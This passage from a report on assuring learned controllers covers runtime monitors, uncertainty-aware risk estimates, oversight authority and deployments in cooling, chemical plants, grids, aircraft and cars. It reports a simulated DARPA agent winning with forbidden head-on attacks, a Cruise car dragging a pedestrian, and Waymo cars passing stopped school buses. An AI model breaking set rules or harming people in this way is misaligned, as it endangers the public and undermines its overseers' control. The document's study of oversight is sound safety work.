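where λ is the size of the bet. The simplest choice of λ makes the score equal to the growth of B since the start. With α = 5%, a run that starts at 0.02 then raises an alarm when B reaches 0.4. But a run that starts at 0.1 would need B to reach 2, and the system could be unsafe from 1 onwards. Cao and colleagues' own method instead bets more when B has recently been rising and nothing when it has been falling.

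The researchers simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting points. In two systems with valid certificates, their method raised false alarms in at most 0.9% of the runs from any starting point, below the permitted 5%. In two other systems, the certificate was invalid, in one case because the researchers changed the system partway through. In both of these, the method's alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of the starting points. With the simplest bet, the rate exceeded 5% for 18% of the starting points in one system and 24% in the other.

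In the system that changed, 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none became unsafe. An alarm means that the certificate can no longer be trusted, not that danger is imminent. A low alarm rate also doesn't prove that a certificate is valid.

The most practical test used a simulated robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When an alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes, the arm still left in 40 runs with the ordinary threshold and in 19 with a lower early alarm threshold. In some of those 19, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated for an alarm. Lowering the threshold raised the limit on the false-alarm probability from 10% to about 27%, although there were no alarms in the fault-free runs.

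The method should work better for slow deterioration than for sudden failures, which still need a filter. Locking the brakes is a convenient response for a robot arm, but an aircraft or a grid has no equivalent. The score also restarts with each run, so the problem of repeated testing partly returns. A monitor that restarted every day with α = 5% could raise up to about 18 false alarms a year on average. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm in a year at 5% would require a daily threshold of 7,300 instead of 20.

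### Estimating risk from partial observations

Monitors often can't observe the state that matters. For example, an aircraft approaching a runway has only noisy camera images of the vehicles on the ground. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that estimate the risk of a future violation from a sequence of such observations and raise an alarm when that risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

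Their monitors use a hidden Markov model, which describes how an unseen state changes and which sensor readings are likely in each state. The usual way to learn one is to count how often each change occurs in simulation. This is dangerous for rare states, because a state that occurred four times and never led to an accident gets an estimated risk of zero.

Skurka and colleagues learn an interval for each probability instead. Suppose the interval starts at 1% to 99%, with the weight of two earlier observations. After four safe visits, its upper end is

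(2 × 0.99 + 0) / (2 + 4) = 33%

and after 400 safe visits it is 0.5%. The monitor uses whichever probabilities within the intervals give the highest risk, so it is cautious where it has little data and becomes less so as data accumulate.

The researchers compared their monitors with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities but still makes mistakes, because it has the same noisy observations. On a typical test, in which one robot tracks another, the ordinary model underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, while the interval model almost never did. The interval model also missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every threshold on nearly all the tests, and raised only modestly more false alarms. Methods that learned to predict risk directly, without a model of the system, were less accurate.

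The exception was a simplified snakes-and-ladders game in which the researchers withheld some of the variables that describe the state. There the interval model sometimes underestimated the risk, so its estimates may not be conservative unless engineers list the right variables. The method also scaled poorly. On a landing scenario with 10,760 states, every monitor's estimates were far from the ideal ones, and a version with 21,520 states didn't finish within 12 hours. All the tests were simulations, and a real grid has vastly more states than either landing scenario.

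### Testing again after a change

A controller needs new tests when the plant changes as well as when the network is retrained, because a change to the plant can make the old tests irrelevant. For example, the three parallel lines described earlier can securely carry 1,000 MW. If a crew takes one out of service for a month, the secure limit falls to 500 MW. A controller still set to 950 MW would load each remaining line to 95% of its rating. That would look normal, but if one line failed, the other would be overloaded.

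A change to the envelope can also invalidate a controller's earlier test results. If Spain lowers its upper voltage limit from 435 to 420 kV, as the blackout investigators recommended, a controller that passed its tests with the voltage at 430 kV would no longer pass. Engineers can search the logs for times when it kept the voltage between 420 and 435 kV, but they need new simulations to find out how it behaves under the lower limit.

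A sensible test set combines the original cases, every incident since the last approval and some cases that the developers haven't seen. The unseen cases matter because developers often use the incidents to retrain the controller. Cao and colleagues adapted their robot's controller with data from its faulty runs, and afterwards only one of the 180 runs left the workspace and 56% completed the task, up from 7%. But these runs began from the same starting positions as before, so they are weak evidence of how the robot would handle new ones.

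Updates can also interrupt monitoring. NERC's standard on transmission operations requires companies to give control-room operators the authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and control equipment. A software team therefore shouldn't be able to take a monitor offline for an update while the grid is under stress. Companies could apply the same rule to updates to a learned controller.

### From logs to safety indicators

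All these checks depend on good records. If a grid company breaches a limit meant to prevent cascading outages, NERC requires it to show that the breach didn't last longer than permitted, for example with logs of the date, time and duration. For a learned controller, the log should also contain the command it proposed, the command the equipment received, the reason for any difference, and the versions of the network and the envelope in force. Without the proposed command, engineers can't tell whether the controller behaved well or the filter corrected it.

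UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, provides a way to judge a product's safety from such records. It requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the product is acceptably safe. Safety performance indicators, which are measures with thresholds, test whether the claims in this argument still hold.

For example, a developer might claim that its car gets unsafely close to the vehicle ahead in at most one of every 10,000 approaches. If the indicator, which is the measured rate, rises to three in 10,000, the claim is in doubt and the developer has to investigate, even if no car has crashed. The average gap would be a poor indicator because it could improve while dangerous approaches became more common.

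### In-service reporting under the UN regulation

A United Nations regulation on automated driving would make this kind of monitoring a condition of approval. The UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted it in June 2026. It requires audited safety management and continuous monitoring and reporting of performance on the road (UN News, 2026). Vehicles must also record and store safety-relevant data, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

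The regulation isn't in force yet. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect when that period ends in January 2027.

Japan's representative explained that these rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to negotiation reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach makes sense for software that will meet situations nobody tested, but how well it works depends heavily on which events manufacturers have to report. In May 2026 the working group still listed thresholds, system updates and the practical implementation of monitoring as topics for further work (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Drafts of the guidance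 were still under revision in September.

The United States belongs to a separate agreement, for which the same forum drafted a parallel global regulation that also covers monitoring after deployment. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country must then incorporate the text into its own rules and may decide that it can't. Since 2021, NHTSA has separately required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems.

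### Who can narrow the envelope or withdraw the controller

On a North American grid, the transmission operator can give binding instructions to power stations in its area. A station's operator may refuse only if an instruction is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The transmission operator can therefore limit a station's output even if it doesn't own the learned controller that sets that output. NERC's standard also requires the transmission operator to follow the more restrictive limit when two parties have different limits for the same equipment.

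A company could apply the same principle to a learned controller by letting anyone responsible for the current shift narrow its envelope or disengage it immediately, while allowing only the people who approved it to widen the envelope again, after new tests. An automated car's manufacturer can narrow the design domain with a software update, for example by excluding rain, and the authority that granted the approval can withdraw it.

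It helps to decide in advance what will trigger a decision to restrict or suspend the controller, as official guidance already recommends for reverting to conventional control. For a battery controller, an evidence score of 20 might reduce its permitted range from 30 to 10 MW, and an overload that its monitor missed might lead to suspension. The developer shouldn't be the only one who can apply these rules, since it may lose money when the controller stops. If an alarm turns out to be false, the owner loses some of the battery's income while engineers look for the cause.

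## What happened when learned controllers and AI advisers were put to work?

Owners have let learned controllers act on their own mainly in cooling systems, chemical plants and a test aircraft. The software used in grid control rooms mostly advises people, and it finds plans more by searching than by learning. The table lists six cases that the builder or operator has described publicly, and all the results are self-reported.

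| Case | What the software controls | Envelope | Who can override it | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | Cooling equipment | Operators' list of constraints, with a second check on site | Data-centre operators, at any time | Energy per unit of cooling, against the level before AI control | About 30% better on average |
| Chemical plant in Japan, 2022–23 | Valves of a distillation column | Product quality and liquid level | Plant operators | Length of continuous control; steam use against manual control | 35 days; 40% less steam |
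| Fadhili gas plant, 2025 | Removal of acid gases from natural gas | Plant limits, without published figures | Plant operators | Use of chemicals, steam and power | 10–15% less chemical and steam, about 5% less power |
| GridOptions, Netherlands | Nothing directly; it proposes substation layouts | At most three open couplers; flows checked with and without a failure | Operators make every decision | Loading of congested lines | Often 10–20% lower |
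| X-62A aircraft, 2022–23 | Manoeuvres of a modified F-16 | Flight limits and combat training rules | Safety pilots on board | Takeovers during practice dogfights | None needed |
| Mercedes-Benz CLA, 2026 | Steering, braking and acceleration | A conventional safety system running in parallel | The driver | No published rate of interventions | None published |

### Data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other data center cooling equipment. Staff decided whether to follow each recommendation. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%.

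Two years later, Google let the system control the cooling in several data centres directly. The operators had asked for this, according to Gamble and Gao (2018) in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. They had learned from the system's recommendations, for example to spread the load across more equipment, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore removed the approval step to save work, and nothing in the account suggests that people were too slow for the cooling system.

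Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination that uses the least energy within the constraints.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The software discards any action whose effect it cannot predict with confidence. It checks the chosen action against the operators' constraints, and the data centre's own control system then checks it again against a separate set. The learned controller runs in the cloud, so this second set is outside it. The software also monitors continuously for violations and communicates constantly with the site. If the software violates a constraint, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules serve as a backup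 controller, and an operator's command overrides the software's.

Gamble and Gao report that savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, and they attribute the rise to learning from more data. But their graph shows a trailing twelve-month average. If that average includes months before the launch, it would have risen even if the controller had learned nothing. For example, if the controller had saved a steady 36% from its first day, the average would have risen from 12% to 30% in nine months, because it would then cover nine months at 36% and three earlier months at 12%.

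Direct control also saved less than the 40% reported for the advisory system. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the controller within a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings. The two percentages may have different baselines, so the gap doesn't measure how much the narrower range reduced savings. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often the system fell back to its conventional rules or how often operators overrode it.

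DeepMind and Google then worked with the building-management company Trane Technologies to test reinforcement learning outside Google's own buildings. One test site was a university campus, and the other combined shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

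These figures are lower than Google's but better supported, because they come from live A/B tests comparing the new controller with the existing one on the same plant. Google's figure compares a plant with its own past, so a mild winter or new equipment could have contributed to it. The buildings were also harder to control, since demand changes with the number of people inside.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane tests as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because the public description also fits a controller that predicts the results of each action and picks the best. Google's controller raises the same safety questions either way, because it relies on networks fitted to data, but it is weak evidence that a controller can learn by trial and error in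 a working plant.

### Chemical and gas plants

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has the longest published record of reinforcement learning in a chemical plant. For 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022, its software set the valves of a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a plant owned by the chemical company JSR. The software had to keep the product within its quality limits and the liquid in the column at the right level, while using as much waste heat as possible.

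Experienced staff had previously set these valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't handle the changing conditions. Yokogawa and JSR trained the software on a simulator and compared its choices with past operating data before connecting it to the plant.

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown. In March 2023 the plant's owner, by then ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use. Yokogawa reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, had worked through all four seasons and hadn't needed a new model after the maintenance. The last result is useful because maintenance often changes how a plant behaves, but one shutdown doesn't show that the model would still work after a larger change.

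In late 2025 Yokogawa reported that several of its learned controllers were running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control a process in which amine absorbs acid gases and steam then recovers the amine for reuse. Yokogawa reports savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power, and says that operators had to intervene by hand less often.

Plants like these normally have interlocks, but Yokogawa didn't report in its announcements how often the learned controllers came close to triggering them. Without that information, the drop in manual interventions is hard to interpret.

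### GridOptions in a Dutch control room

Leyli-abadi and colleagues call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission system operator's control room. TenneT built it for part of its 110 kV grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. The first version covers nine substations and plans each day the evening before.

The software that Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe in *GridOptions Tool* calculates the flows for every permitted layout of the nine substations at each time step of the next day. It then treats the day as a route through these layouts, where each change of layout and each heavily loaded line adds a penalty, and finds the route with the lowest total penalty. It repeats this with many different weightings of TenneT's objectives and selects about 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another. None of these steps uses a trained network. TenneT's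 existing planning program then checks the selected plans with a full power-flow calculation.

TenneT found that it couldn't use the tool this way every day, because the calculations took too long and operators had to study each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before applying it. In the first deployment, the software therefore evaluated a fixed shortlist of plans against each new day's forecast. A separate search for new plans ran on past days, and TenneT updated the shortlist about once a month, after reviewing the candidates with operators.

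This makes it more likely that operators understand the plan they choose, but the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list. TenneT seems to have made the right choice for a first version, because an operator who doesn't understand a plan can't judge it and can only trust the software blindly or ignore it.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. A line forecast to reach 115% of its limit would then be loaded to between 92% and 104%, so the plan might remove the overload or only reduce it. They left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article and give no figures for how often operators used the tool or followed its plans.

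For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed eight TenneT operators in the control room over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. The operators consulted GridOptions to compare its options with their own judgement. Koster describes the tool as still in early development. The study was exploratory, so it can't establish how much the operators relied on the tool.

One event that Koster observed shows a limit of any adviser that works from forecasts:

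1. A line reached 110% of its limit although the forecast had shown no congestion there.
2. At 120%, the operator tested two changes of layout, but neither was enough.
3. He isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but gave up N−1 security for a while.
4. He then asked two producers to cut their output, so that he could restore the normal layout.
5. While waiting, he found the cause. A plant that had declared an output of 0 MW was producing 70 MW.

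GridOptions uses the same kind of forecast, which would not have shown any need for a remedy the evening before. The forecasts in this control room ran only every one to three hours, and operators spent much of their time comparing them with live measurements. Software that detected the undeclared 70 MW might have helped here, but a better search for plans would not have.

### Thirteen grid operators

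GridOptions is one of several such tools. NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, reviewed software that looks for better grid layouts in *Network Topology Optimisation*, which draws on interviews with six suppliers and nine transmission operators. NESO counted 13 operators with tools that were "partially developed and operational", and none of the tools had been live for more than three years.

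That number makes the field sound more advanced than it is. According to the same review, the tools are still used only in test environments or for limited control-room support. Typically, a support team runs the simulations and advises the operators. No tool handles thermal, voltage and stability limits automatically, accurately and at scale. Most rely on the linear approximation of power flow, and none is fully integrated with the systems that operators use to monitor and control the grid.

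The largest documented saving is $100 million in congestion costs, from one supplier's tool in North America. For Great Britain, NESO estimates that combining two or three switching actions could save a further 1–3% of balancing costs, or £25 million to £75 million a year based on the 2023/24 total of £2.5 billion. University studies suggest that constraint costs could fall by up to half, but NESO notes that this would require more simultaneous switching than operators could practically carry out.

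Operators don't seem to be the main obstacle. NESO found that they are open to AI tools that help with their work. It recommends completing a first version for Great Britain, covering only thermal limits, by March 2028 and a full version by April 2036. NESO therefore doesn't expect a learned voltage controller for the whole British grid soon.

According to the review, a handful of operators are in the early stages of using machine learning. In Germany, the research project *InnOpTEM* developed four methods for including layout changes in congestion management. One of them trains several agents by reinforcement learning. The methods are currently used mainly for decision support.

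A simulation suggests why operators are cautious. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) tested a learned agent that had won the 2022 grid-operation competition. The agent planned about 245 congested days on a simulated grid with 118 substations. It removed more than 99% of the congestion when it could both switch equipment and change power stations' output, and about 95% when it could only switch equipment.

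They then tested the switching plans on days when the wind differed from the forecast. In two tests, all wind farms produced 10% more or 10% less than expected. In the other two, output rose by 25% in one half of the grid and fell by 25% in the other. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share did much worse than no action, with "potentially disastrous overflows". Forecast errors do occur in practice, as with the undeclared 70 MW in Koster's account. The average results don't show these failures, but an operator who reviews the plan and a live check before each switching action could catch some of them.

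### The X-62A

The fastest system in the table is the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. In December 2022, learned agents flew it for the first time, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In September 2023, they flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

DARPA had a particular reason to test whether the agents would follow rules. In a simulated contest it held in 2020, a learned agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil, partly with head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. Near misses had no consequences for the agent in simulation. When flying real aircraft, the agents had to follow the same training rules as human pilots and stay within the aircraft's flight limits.

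The X-62A has its own form of runtime assurance. If a manoeuvre exceeds preset limits, the aircraft's computers disengage the experimental software and return control to the safety pilot through the F-16's normal flight controls. The pilots can also disengage the software themselves, but according to DARPA they didn't need to during the dogfights.

The aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, they would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, less than half the average time drivers needed to take over in the studies described earlier. A safety pilot can stop an exercise that is starting to go wrong, but can't be the only protection against a sudden turn towards the other aircraft.

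The team made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that time. Even if none had needed a takeover, the flights would rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight, and because the software changed, they didn't all test the same system. Unsurprisingly, DARPA also reported some differences between simulation and flight after the first tests. The programme shows that a learned controller can fly a fast aircraft within strict rules on a test range, but it provides little evidence of how often one would fail in regular service.

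### Two driving systems in one car

In January 2026 the chip company Nvidia described a "dual-stack" design for the driving software it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. A trained model turns camera and sensor data directly into a driving path. A conventional system, with separate steps for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning, runs at the same time as a guardrail. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a separate evaluator decides whether the car can trust the trained model in the current situation, and switches to the conventional system if it can't.

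This is close to the Simplex architecture, but the backup is a conventional driving system, which is much more complicated than a rule that simply brakes. It can keep the car driving when the learned model is unsure, where a simple backup would have to stop it in traffic. But it also has to recognise pedestrians and predict what they will do, so engineers can't verify it as completely as a braking rule.

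The car has a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Nvidia does not report in its announcement how often the conventional system overrules the learned one. That rate would be the most useful number for judging the design, especially if Nvidia also published how often the conventional system was right.

### Air traffic and rail

No air traffic or rail case belongs in the table yet. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, began in 2021 and aimed to have AI control a section of airspace in live trials. Its agent Hawk was graded in simulation and was still unsatisfactory on safety in August 2025. These grades justify more testing in simulation or shadow mode, but not letting the agent instruct real aircraft.

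Leyli-abadi and colleagues mention an automatic dispatching assistant at Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, that is meant to find better routes faster when trains run late. The newer work they describe, in which several learned agents reschedule trains together, takes place in simulators such as Flatland. Swiss Federal Railways already has a system that monitors traffic and offers alternative routes in real time, but such systems traditionally rely on conventional optimisation.

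### Failures and withdrawals

The accounts of cooling systems and chemical plants describe no accidents or withdrawals. That may be because there were few, but companies also have little reason to publicise a trial they ended. The record for road vehicles is fuller because crashes happen in public and regulators require companies to report them.

The Tempe crash led Uber to halt its tests for nine months. A more serious withdrawal followed an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

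Pulling over caused further injuries here because the software had incorrectly identified what had happened, although the maneuver is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. A fallback therefore needs its own safety envelope. For example, a car might have to stay where it is after a collision until a person confirms that nobody is underneath.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

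In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses, which is illegal when children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after an earlier software change. Waymo kept its cars on the road while it worked on the problem. The rule was simple and well known, so the repeated violations show how hard it can be to confirm that an update has fixed a learned system's behaviour.

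### How far the record supports wider authority

The industrial cases share several conditions. The processes are slow, with five minutes between decisions in Google's data centres. Conventional equipment enforces limits on site. The software controls one process within a narrow range, and if it goes wrong, staff can return to their previous rules or manual control.

The X-62A shows that a slow process isn't essential, but DARPA replaced that protection with a specially modified aircraft, safety pilots and an empty test range, all of which are expensive. An owner who wants to use a learned controller on a fast system in regular service will have to find an equivalent for each of these or do without them.

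These conditions make the trials safer but limit what they can show. Google's controller ran within a deliberately narrow range, so its record is not evidence of how it would behave outside that range. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured, and each step would have needed new evidence. The 35 days at the Japanese plant, if counted as independent trials, rule out only failure rates above about 8% a day. The following year of operation is much stronger evidence, but only for that distillation column.

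The record supports using learned controllers in similar places, such as a building's heating, a pumping station or a battery with its own protection. If the learned controller fails there, the interlocks still work, the old controller takes over, and the owner loses some energy savings.

A good record in data centres offers much less support for letting a learned controller manage voltage across a national grid. In the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, and the collapse depended partly on settings outside the grid operator's control. A controller could have a perfect record in a hundred data centres without ever facing a failure that fast or settings its operator couldn't control.
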